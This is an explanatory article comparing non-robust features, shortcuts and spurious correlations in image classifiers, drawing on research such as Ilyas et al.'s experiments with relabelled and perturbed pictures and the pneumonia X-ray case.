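# Non-robust features, shortcuts and spurious correlations: how they differ and what each shows about the concepts neural networks learn

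## What can an image classifier pick up besides the object it was meant to recognise?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values come from examples. A network learns from pictures labelled "cow", without a description of a cow, so it can learn to rely on anything in those pictures that goes along with the label, whether that is the animal, the meadow under it, or a pattern in the pixels too faint for a person to notice.

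Common names for these other patterns include *non-robust feature*, *shortcut* and *spurious correlation*. The terms have slightly different meanings, though writers often use them interchangeably. Whether a pattern is a non-robust feature depends on how a tiny change to the image affects it, whether a rule is a shortcut depends on how well it works on new kinds of data, and whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the task was supposed to be about. The neutral word *cue* covers all of them and means any pattern in the input that a model can use to predict the label.

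### Learning from labels

Supervised training starts from a collection of labelled pictures. For each picture in a batch, the network assigns probabilities to the possible labels. A formula called the loss turns these into a penalty, which is small if the right label got a high probability and large if it didn't. The training program then computes the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter slightly so that the penalty falls. It makes these changes, moves on to the next batch, and repeats the process many times.

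The loss penalises wrong labels but has no term for right labels reached for a bad reason. As a result, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), "a tail" or "ears" is no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts the label equally well. The paper uses "feature" to mean any number that one can compute from an image, such as how furry it looks. A child who learns the word "cow" already knows that animals move about and stay the same animal wherever they go, but a network that starts from nothing has only pixel values and labels. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass and most of the other animals don't, responding to grass lowers the loss, so training will tend to make the network respond to grass.

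A network won't necessarily use every available cue. Its design, the data and the details of the training procedure together make some cues easier to pick up than others. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that telling categories apart is a more limited task than knowing what their members are like. If texture alone separates the cats from the elephants in a dataset, a classifier can score well while ignoring shape, even though a person wouldn't call a cat-shaped animal with elephant skin an elephant.

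### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

The standard way to check a classifier is to split the available pictures at random before training, train on one part, and test on the rest. Researchers call this an i.i.d. test (for "independent and identically distributed") because the random split means both parts come from the same distribution. It is a good way to detect a network that has merely memorised its training pictures, but it can't detect one that relies on the wrong cue if that cue is as common in the test pictures as in the training pictures, which a random split more or less ensures.

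In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by the shape, go by the position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on test pictures drawn from the same distribution as the training pictures (an i.i.d. test). The network had learned the position rule, but this became clear only when the researchers moved the stars and moons around and its accuracy fell to chance. Nearly everyone would say the network was meant to use shape, but nothing in the training data singled out shape as the intended rule.

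Moving the shapes around is an example of an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data. Other examples are testing on photographs from a new country or scans from another hospital. A weakness of such tests is that somebody has to think of them. A test set that varied the size of the stars and moons but kept their positions would have exposed a pixel-counting rule but not the position rule. So passing one o.o.d. test shows only that a network doesn't depend on one or a few suspected cues, and it may still rely on others.

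Animals can also solve a task using a cue the experimenters did not intend. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared when the experimenters controlled for odour.

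### Changing an image on purpose

An o.o.d. test usually changes something that people can see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a network can also fail when the change is too small to see. The researchers took photographs that a network classified correctly and computed slight changes to the pixels that would make it misclassify them. The network then labelled a series of the altered photographs as an ostrich, whatever they showed. They named these altered inputs *adversarial examples*, and the change is called an *adversarial perturbation*.

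The best-known example came a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). A network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change that the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls "unnoticeable". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject with a panda.

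During training, the gradient shows how to adjust the parameters to lower the loss on a fixed picture. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient to find how to adjust the picture to raise the loss. For each number in the image, the gradient shows whether to make that part of the picture slightly brighter or slightly darker.

A digital photograph usually stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each running from 0 to 255. A common limit for adversarial perturbations is 4/255, which lets each number change by at most four steps, so a value of 100 can become anything from 96 to 104. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. For the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, researchers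 often allow 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues needed less for the panda, only about one step, the smallest change that such an image format can record. Limits on pixel values are a convenient stand-in for what people care about, which is whether the picture looks the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained how such small changes can have an effect by using a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds up the results. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that every weight has a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that pixel values run from 0 to 1. If an attacker moves each number by 4/255 in whichever direction raises the score, each change adds less than 0.0002, but together they add about 24. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, shifting the score by about 0.06. A perturbation too weak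 to see can therefore change the score greatly, provided that someone has chosen the direction of every change.

Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the explanation to apply. The question is still open. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) still counts adversarial examples among deep learning's "most perplexing phenomena" and proposes a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

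The usual defence is *adversarial training*, which trains the network on attacked pictures. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes it as one search inside another. The inner search looks for a change to the training picture, within the budget, that maximises the loss. In the four main classifiers that Reznik and colleagues studied, this search took three steps. The outer search adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered picture, which keeps its original label. The process then repeats with new pictures, and each attack is computed against the updated network. The network comes to rely less on cues that a change of four steps per number can erase or reverse, because they are of little use in this training.

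Adversarial training has a fairly narrow effect. It makes a network's answers steadier under small changes of the kind it trained against, which Reznik and colleagues argue is a separate matter from sorting pictures the way people do. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones and found that the adversarially trained models were, on average, less accurate on unaltered pictures.

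### A panda, a cow and an X-ray

Discussions of what networks learn also cite two cases besides the panda, one of which involves cows. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels a commercial image-tagging service gave to three photographs of cattle. For cows on a pasture, it returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with 99% confidence. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. For a third photograph, also taken at the seaside, its most specific label for the animal was "mammal". Geirhos and colleagues interpret this as a sign that grass had become an unintended predictor of cows. That is a natural reading, but the three photographs only illustrate it, because a beach differs from a pasture in more than the grass. The paper's own experiments use images of wild animals taken by automatic cameras.

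The other example is a chest X-ray. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on scans from more than one hospital. About a third of the scans from one hospital were labelled "pneumonia", against roughly one in a hundred from another. Anything that identifies the hospital therefore predicts the disease fairly well, including a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The token stood out in a second network, which the researchers had trained to name the hospital, but most other parts of the scan also revealed the hospital, so the token is best treated as the most visible of many such clues. This differs a bit from how the study is often retold, with the network diagnosing pneumonia from the token.

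Non-robust features, shortcuts and spurious correlations differ in ways that become clear when we ask specific questions about them. Viewed broadly, they look like the same failure, because in each case the classifier's answer seems to depend on something other than the object the label names.

People can see some of these cues, such as grass, or a metal token once somebody points it out, but they can't see what changed in the panda image.

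A cue that works on the training data may stop working on new data. A classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows will succeed on most farms and fail on a beach. The token on one hospital's X-rays may not help predict pneumonia at the next hospital, which might use a different token or have a different share of pneumonia patients. The panda's perturbation acts on some faint pattern, and we can't tell by reasoning alone whether that pattern would keep working on new data.

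It is less obvious which of these features count as unintended. Anyone who wants a pneumonia detector would immediately reject the token. Grass is a less clear case, because people also recognise things faster in their usual surroundings, though they cope much better than classifiers when the surroundings are wrong. It is hard to say that anybody intended or forbade the use of patterns that nobody knew were there.

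Cues also differ in whether a tiny change can flip them. In the panda example it can, because the perturbation was built to do that, while turning a meadow into a beach takes large changes all over the picture. The distinction isn't clean, though, because a small, well-chosen perturbation might change a network's internal measure of "grass" while the grass looks exactly the same to us.

These distinctions matter most for a claim broader than any one of these cases, that neural networks sort the world by *alien concepts*: categories or properties that people do not have, cannot perceive or cannot translate into their own. Adversarial examples like the panda are the usual evidence. Goodfellow and colleagues took them to suggest that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. Ilyas and colleagues called the features responsible "incomprehensible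 to humans". *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the worry that a network meant to recognise birds may have learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" instead, although its conclusion is fairly hopeful that adversarial training can help.

The cow and X-ray examples offer no such support for this claim. Grass is a familiar concept, and a radiologist who hears about the token and the two hospitals will see at once why the token predicts the hospital. In both cases, the classifier relies on a familiar concept where it shouldn't. Hundreds of such failures would be good reasons to distrust the classifiers involved, but they wouldn't help show that networks use categories foreign to us.

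Geirhos and colleagues partly group the three together, interpreting adversarial examples as "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning. They may well be right about the cause, since training reinforces any feature that lowers the loss, whether it is a faint pixel pattern or a patch of grass. But a common cause does not determine whether people could ever understand the faint patterns as they understand grass, and the claim about alien concepts depends on whether they could.

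## How do the definitions of non-robust feature, shortcut and spurious correlation differ?

Researchers have defined the three terms separately, for different kinds of thing. A non-robust feature is a number that one can compute from an image, a shortcut is a rule that a trained model follows, and a spurious correlation is a relation within a dataset. The training data alone is not enough to apply any of these definitions, because each also depends on a choice that people make.

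### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues consider a task with two labels, written +1 and −1 (for example "cow" and "not a cow"). They write a feature as f(x), where x is the picture, and to make features comparable they shift and rescale each one so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is *ρ-useful* (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0,

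where y is the label and E means the average over the data distribution. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature and the label have the same sign, so a high average means that the feature tends to be high for cows and low for everything else. If both labels are equally common, this average is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which can't exceed 1.

The definition of robustness adds an attacker, who may change each picture by any perturbation δ from an allowed set Δ. A feature is *γ-robustly useful* (gamma) if

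E[ lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

The minimum is taken inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate change for each picture, knowing its correct label. A *useful, non-robust feature* comfortably passes the usefulness test but fails the robustness test even when γ is 0, so its average under attack is negative. The attack therefore makes the feature point to the wrong label on average, rather than only weakening it.

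Neither formula includes what a person can see. People do choose Δ, which sets the changes that count as small, and Ilyas and colleagues write that the features are non-robust under "a human-selected notion of similarity". But the formulas would work just as well with a Δ unrelated to eyesight. Their abstract calls the features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but this is an inference that does not follow from the definitions alone. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), which adapts the definitions to tasks with more than two labels, is more careful and describes unrecognisability as a "side-effect" of brittleness that holds "generally".

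The definition of a useful non-robust feature also covers some mixtures of a robust feature and a useless, fragile one, an observation Ilyas and colleagues credit to Gabriel Goh. For example, a feature could be the sum of a measure of furriness and a meaningless, greatly amplified pixel pattern. The sum still predicts "cat" because of the fur, but an attacker can reverse the prediction by changing the pixels. It therefore meets the definition, even though only the furriness measure is predictive. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow this but argue that their experimental results rule it out for the features they studied.

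A successful attack doesn't prove that a non-robust feature was involved. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for altered pictures that fool a network without directly using any such feature. The panda picture that was misclassified as a gibbon could in principle be one of these, but we can't tell from the mistake alone.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that passes an i.i.d. test, which uses new data from the training distribution, but is not the intended solution. They sort decision rules into nested sets, using their example of stars and moons. The largest set contains every possible rule, including "answer 'star' if the picture contains a white pixel", which fails because moons contain white pixels too. The next set contains the rules that give the right answers on the training pictures. Some of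 these overfit, so they fail the i.i.d. test. The rules that pass it form a smaller set, which includes classifying by shape, by position and by the number of white pixels. The innermost set is the intended solution, which also works on o.o.d. tests.

This definition of a shortcut does not depend on how large or visible a change is. A rule is a shortcut because it fails some test that the intended rule would pass, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". They say a good out-of-distribution test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined right answer, and be one that most current models fail. Pictures of white noise would not meet the second condition, since no label is correct for them. The third condition concerns which tests are worth running, and the tests it excludes will change as models improve.

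Whether a network can take a given shortcut also depends on its design. The small network that sorted stars from moons by position was fully connected, so each pixel had its own weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same operations everywhere in the image, could not have taken that shortcut.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, replace the o.o.d. test with a comparison between two features. In their example, handwritten digits are red or green, and the task is to separate digits below 5 from the rest. Some pairs of pictures differ in colour but share a digit class, and a model that relies on colour will wrongly separate them. Other pairs share a colour but differ in digit class, and the same model will wrongly group them together. For each set of pairs, Li and colleagues calculate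 the share to which the model gives matching answers, minus the share whose true labels match. Colour is a shortcut relative to digit class if this score is lower for the pairs that differ in colour. A model that used only colour would score −1 on those pairs and +1 on the others. The size of the bias is half the difference between the two scores, so here it is 1, the maximum.

This definition of a shortcut doesn't require a new dataset, but it is very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if some feature determines the label exactly, then any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has at least one shortcut relative to that feature. A network that misreads a few smudged digits would have a shortcut by this definition. Ordinarily, the word suggests something narrower, a particular trick that someone could identify.

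### Spurious correlations

In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) define a correlation between the label and an input feature as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. In their running example, a classifier should tell waterbirds from landbirds by the bird itself. Water in the background correlates with the label "waterbird", but this correlation is spurious because a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird.

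Steinmann and colleagues divide spurious correlations by origin. The link between waterbirds and water is *world-induced*, because it would appear even in a perfect record of the world. If every waterbird picture in a dataset carried a photographer's signature and no landbird picture did, the link between signature and label would be *sampling-induced*, because it would come from the way the pictures were collected. Sampling-induced correlations can also be deliberate. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds pictures with a small coloured patch and a chosen label to the training set, so that the patch later triggers that label. Steinmann and colleagues call such a patch an "adversarial feature", which is easy to confuse with a non-robust feature. The two differ in that the patch can be plainly visible and the attacker changes the training data as well as the test picture.

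On this account, a shortcut appears when a model relies on a spurious correlation, so a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a particular network ignores. Whether a feature is relevant or spurious depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the aim were to sort the same images by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious.

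In a rival definition, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. In the formal version, the attribute occurs with more than one label, as grass does if a few camels stand on it. Steinmann and colleagues object that the strength of a correlation shouldn't decide whether it is spurious, since even a perfect correlation can be. The objection seems right. In the training pictures of stars and moons, the network could rely on position because it matched the label every time.

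Statisticians, by contrast, call a correlation spurious when there is no causal link between the two quantities, whether it arose by chance or because something else affects both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Their correlation is spurious because the phase of the moon affects both, and changing the tide wouldn't brighten the night. The correlation is also stable, so one could predict tides from moonlight fairly well for years.

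Bell and Wang examined how 287 machine-learning papers decide that a correlation is spurious, and only 12 of them (4%) relied on causation. The most common reason, given in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation fails to hold on new data. Another 36% cited irrelevance to the task, 28% cited harm to people, and 18% said that a person doing the task wouldn't use the correlation. Many papers gave more than one reason. The metal token on the X-rays is spurious for all four reasons, so it is a poor example for telling the meanings apart.

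Under the meaning used in that 18% of papers, it is circular to argue that networks learn alien concepts because they use spurious cues. If "spurious" just means that people wouldn't use the cue, then a finding that a network uses spurious cues already implies that it works differently from people, and isn't independent evidence for that conclusion.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, November 2026) gives a definition that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, so the spurious part and the label are dependent given the core part. In deployment, the spurious part adds no information beyond the core part, so it and the label are independent given the core part. This definition refers to neither human habits nor the purpose of the task.

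In their own application, the researchers trained models to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, not the size of the differences between them, so stretching the scale of the values without changing their order can't affect the result. A model that used all the available measurements explained 85% of the variation in the algorithms' relative performance on the original problems, but only 23% on the stretched ones. The case is unusual because the researchers could prove which information was irrelevant, rather than having to decide, as people do when classifying birds.

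Read strictly, however, this definition excludes some textbook shortcuts. In the stars and moons example, shape fully determines the label, so position adds no further information and the first condition fails, yet the network still used position. The definition works best when the core part is noisy, as it usually is in practice, because another cue can then add information about the label.

### Causes and confounders

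Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022) define shortcuts with causal diagrams in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*. In these diagrams, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Two quantities tend to be associated if an open path links them. The path can follow the arrows from one quantity to the other, or it can pass through a common cause of both.

Their example is a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays from four hospitals. The disease makes the lungs look cloudy at every hospital. This path is the same in training and deployment, so cloudiness is not a shortcut. The disease also affects which hospital admits a patient, and each hospital prints its own watermark on the scan. That path disappears at a fifth hospital that prints no watermark, so the watermark is a shortcut. The number of ribs has no path to the disease, so it is irrelevant.

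The diagram shows why "correlation without causation" doesn't distinguish the watermark from the cloudiness. Both are downstream of COVID-19, and neither causes it. They differ only in whether the path from the disease to the feature still holds at a new hospital. A feature is therefore a shortcut only relative to the places where people will use the model. The watermark wouldn't be a shortcut if the model were used only in the original four hospitals. Bellamy and colleagues call their classification informal because they don't specify how much a path can change before it counts as a different one.

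They also mention a cue that no one could crop out. Scanners from different manufacturers encode X-rays slightly differently, leaving a "signature" invisible to the human eye. This signature is an artefact, a pattern that comes from the instrument rather than the patient. If different hospitals or patient groups use different makes of scanner, the signature can predict the disease.

Machine-learning papers often call the watermark or the watery background a *confounder*. In causal research the word has a narrower meaning and applies only when studying the effect of one thing on another. Suppose researchers want to know whether coffee causes heart disease. If smokers drink more coffee and smoking damages the heart, coffee drinkers will have more heart disease even if coffee is harmless. Smoking confounds the comparison, and comparing coffee drinkers with non-drinkers separately among smokers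 and among non-smokers helps to remove the error.

The traditional definition of a confounder was roughly "a variable associated with both the exposure and the outcome". In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain that this definition is inadequate because adjusting for some variables that meet it creates an error where there was none. Suppose that stress makes people drink coffee, that an inherited condition harms the heart, and that either can cause insomnia. Among people with insomnia, those without stress are more likely to have the inherited condition, since something must have caused their insomnia. Adjusting for insomnia would therefore link coffee to heart disease even if the two were unrelated.

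VanderWeele and Shpitser compare six candidate definitions of a confounder. For each, they ask whether adjusting for all the variables it counts as confounders removes the whole error, and whether each of those variables helps to remove or reduce the error in at least some analysis. Only one definition passes both tests. It defines a confounder as a variable, fixed before the exposure, that belongs to at least one minimal set of variables that make the people with and without the exposure comparable once adjusted for. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would also make them comparable.

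In the bird example, the causal meaning of "confounder" is nearly the reverse of the loose one. Steinmann and colleagues suppose that a bird's characteristics cause both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. The confounder is then the bird's characteristics, which the classifier should use, and the background is only one of their effects. Steinmann and colleagues recommend calling the background a shortcut and keeping "confounder" for the common cause. In the COVID-19 diagram, the watermark is a shortcut but there is no confounder, because the disease leads to the watermark through the hospital.

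### Four cues under an attack and a change of data

A small artificial dataset makes it possible to compare the definitions with exact numbers. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each picture consists of four measurements:

- The *shape* is y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.
- The *background* is s plus noise of the same size, where s is also +1 or −1. It agrees with y in 95% of the training pictures but in only 50% of the pictures in a new dataset.
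- The *faint stable pattern* is 0.05 times y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.
- The *faint camera trace* is 0.05 times s′ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, where s′ agrees with y as often as s does, in training and in the new dataset alike.

An attacker may move each measurement by up to 0.1. The usefulness of the shape is its average product with the label, 1, divided by its total standard deviation, √2 (about 1.41), which gives 0.71. The attacker can lower the average product to 0.9, which reduces the usefulness to 0.64. The faint stable pattern has an average product of 0.05 and a total standard deviation of about 0.071, so its usefulness is also 0.71. The attacker can lower this average product to −0.05, which makes the usefulness −0.71. The other rows are calculated the same way, with 0.9 in place of 1 because s and s′ are sometimes wrong.

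| Cue | Usefulness in training | Under attack | In the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Background | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Faint stable pattern | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Faint camera trace | 0.64 | −0.78 | 0 |

The two faint cues fail under the attack, and the background and the camera trace fail in the new dataset. In this example, a cue's result on one test doesn't help predict its result on the other. The attack barely affects the background, which becomes useless in the new dataset, while the faint stable pattern fails under the attack but still works in the new dataset.

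The table also shows why training would pick up the faint stable pattern even when the shape is available as a cue. A classifier that uses only the sign of the shape is right 84% of the time, and so is one that uses only the faint stable pattern. A classifier that multiplies the faint pattern by 20, making it as strong as the shape, and adds the two together is right 92% of the time, because the noise in one partly cancels the noise in the other. Under attack, this combined classifier is right 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while the shape-only classifier would be right 82% of the time.

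Both columns depend on choices people made. With an attack limit of 0.04 instead of 0.1, the faint stable pattern would keep a usefulness of 0.14 and count as a robust feature. With a limit of 1.1, even the shape would become non-robust. Similarly, the camera trace would keep its usefulness of 0.64 in a new dataset whose makers had used the same cameras in the same way.

The definitions differ most in how they classify the faint stable pattern. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, it is a useful non-robust feature. Under Tanaka and colleagues' conditional-independence definition, it belongs to the core part of the input, because it carries information that the shape lacks and still does in the new dataset. Bellamy and colleagues would presumably agree that it isn't a shortcut, provided that whatever links it to the label stays the same. For Steinmann and colleagues, the classification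 depends on what the task's designers intended. If they wanted the classifier to use shape, the pattern is spurious even though it never fails on natural data.

"Faint" describes the size of the signal on the scale used to measure the attacker's changes. The table doesn't measure what people can see, and a person might be unusually sensitive to some small patterns and unable to see some large ones. Experiments on people would be needed to find out whether the small signals in real pictures are also the invisible ones.

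### How the terms ran together

Much of the merging of these terms goes back to the 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, which aimed to group many failures under one name. Its examples of shortcut features in datasets include grassy backgrounds and "high-frequency patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye", for which it cites Ilyas and colleagues. High-frequency patterns are fine details that change from one pixel to the next. The paper also describes an adversarial attack as a kind of out-of-distribution test that uses the worst possible data for a particular model.

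The conclusion depends mostly on this second step. If an attack counts as an o.o.d. test, then relying on the faint stable pattern is a shortcut, because it fails a test that relying on shape would pass. If only naturally collected data count, it isn't a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues consistently take the broader view, though they write cautiously that a successful attack indicates that "something akin to shortcut learning may be occurring". But on the broader view, calling a cue a shortcut no longer implies that it will fail on new photographs, which is what most readers take from the example of the cow on the beach.

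In a later survey, Ye and colleagues name reliance on spurious correlations as a major cause of both adversarial examples and failures on shifted data. Their examples of spurious cues are backgrounds, textures and secondary objects. They say researchers have studied the same problem as "shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness, simplicity bias, and so on". In another survey, Steinmann and colleagues also treat "shortcut", "spurious correlation", the loose sense of "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour" (after a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reading its questioners' faces) as names for one underlying issue. They wrote their definitions to bring some order to the terminology.

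In May 2026, Li and colleagues wrote that the field "still lacks a unified, formal definition of shortcut features". They found three meanings in use: a feature that fails when the data change, a feature whose link to the label isn't causal, and a feature that is adversarially brittle. They cite Ilyas and colleagues for the third, whose definition contains no condition about new datasets or causes. Li and colleagues call the three meanings complementary, but they can also contradict each other. For example, a faint pattern that stays predictive when the data change is a shortcut under the third meaning but not the first.

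*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) merges the three terms. It reports a "prevailing view" of non-robust features as "spurious shortcuts", and challenges part of that view by showing that such features can also mislead a network on unaltered pictures. The researchers compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet. They gave the name "Spurious Set" to the pictures that only the ordinary network classified correctly, about 10% in their main comparison, because they reasoned that it must have relied on brittle patterns to do so.

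When Zhang and colleagues filtered out the fine detail, the ordinary network's accuracy on this set fell from 100% to 24%, which is some evidence that the patterns are brittle. The word "spurious" is harder to justify. All the pictures come from ImageNet's standard validation set, so the comparison doesn't test whether the patterns would hold in different data, and nobody examined whether they were relevant to the task. The size of the set also depends heavily on the network chosen for comparison. With the same ordinary network and the same pictures to draw from, the set contained 3,803 pictures when the comparison network had mild adversarial training and 8,463 when the training was much stronger. The stronger training had lowered the comparison network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 73% to 63%, so it got more of them wrong.

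## Do networks learn patterns that predict the label but look like noise to people?

A successful attack doesn't show why it worked. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a set of replies to critics in the online journal *Distill*, describes two possible reasons. In "World 1", the attack exploits the network's strong response to a pattern that doesn't help it classify new pictures. Better training might remove this quirk. In "World 2", the attack reverses a pattern that does help, so fixing the weakness may make the network less accurate.

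The main evidence for World 2 comes from the same team's original paper. Ilyas and colleagues altered the training pictures, trained new networks on them in the ordinary way, and tested those networks on unaltered test pictures. They worked mostly with CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 50,000 training pictures.

### Keeping only what a robust network uses

In the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a network that had already gone through adversarial training. The network computes its answer from the numbers in its second-to-last layer, so those numbers contain every feature the answer depends on. For each training picture, say of a cat, they picked another at random, perhaps of a ship. They changed the ship's pixels in 1,000 small steps until the second-to-last layer gave nearly the same numbers for it as for the cat, and labelled the result "cat". Because they picked the starting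 picture without regard to the label, anything left over from the ship shouldn't help predict "cat".

As a control, they made another dataset the same way but used an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one. To a person, the control pictures tend to look like the starting pictures, so a picture that looks like a ship may be labeled "cat".

The table shows how accurately networks trained on each dataset classified the original test pictures. The attack limits apply to the total change in a picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, a limit of 0.5 allows each value to change by about 2.3 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

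| Training | No attack | Attack limit 0.25 | Attack limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures matched to the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the "robustified" pictures withstood about half of the weaker attacks, although its training included no attacks. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the network's design or the training procedure. The gap between 48.2% and 82.5% is harder to interpret. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment with a different kind of attack, which can change each number in a picture by up to 8/255, and found a much larger gap: 2.0% accuracy for the network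 trained on robustified pictures, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. The researchers then used the network trained on robustified pictures to make another matched dataset. Its pictures looked like their starting pictures, much as in the control dataset, which suggests that this network was using non-robust features and that the robustified pictures still contained some.

The control network's result is more surprising because it reached 87.7% after training on pictures that a person would call mislabelled. But the matching procedure didn't limit how much a picture could change from its starting point, so this result alone doesn't prove that the useful patterns were small.

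### Labelling a cat "deer"

The next experiment did limit the change. Ilyas and colleagues gave every training picture a target class, then perturbed the picture, within a total limit of 0.5, so that an ordinary trained network would assign it to that class. They then replaced the correct label with the target. A picture of a cat whose target was "deer" still looked like a cat but was now labelled "deer".

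They chose the targets in two ways. For the *random set*, they drew each target at random from all the classes. For the *permuted set*, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog was labeled "frog". They trained new networks on these sets alone, then tested them on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
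|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Permuted | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to judge against chance than the Restricted ImageNet figures. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet combines 203 of ImageNet's categories into nine groups of animals, and 118 of those categories are dogs, so without rebalancing, a classifier that always answered "dog" would be right about 58% of the time. Neither relabelled set favours that answer, though, since the random set spreads its labels evenly and the permuted set gives the dogs another label.

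The permuted set gives the lower accuracy but the stronger evidence. Engstrom and colleagues explain why with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift by 0.1. The feature is robust because a shift of 0.1 can't change its sign. If the new labels are random, the average product of feature and label starts at 0, and the attack raises it to 0.1 by pushing the feature towards the new label. A new network could learn the robust feature from this small correlation and classify the test pictures correctly without using non-robust features. If the labels are permuted instead, so that every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the average product starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9. A network that learns the feature from these labels learns it backwards and gets the test pictures wrong.

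Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much the robust features could contribute by taking ten features from a simple robust classifier, each a weighted sum of the pixel values, and training a new classifier on those features alone. When trained on the random set, the new classifier correctly labeled 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, so part of the 63.3% could come from robust features. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result.) More complicated robust features might account for more. With the permuted set, the same method gave 6.8%, below chance, as one would expect if the robust features pointed to the wrong labels.

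A network trained on the permuted set could learn that things shaped like cats are "deer", or that pictures with the faint deer pattern are "deer". On an ordinary picture of a cat, the shape rule gives "deer" and the faint patterns give "cat". Ilyas and colleagues found that the network gave the correct class for 43.7% of the test pictures and the next class in the list for 16.2%, so it relied more on the faint patterns. They then repeated the experiment with perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network. These perturbations should contain few useful non-robust features. A network trained on the resulting pictures gave the correct class for only 5.8% of the test pictures and the next class for 65.5%.

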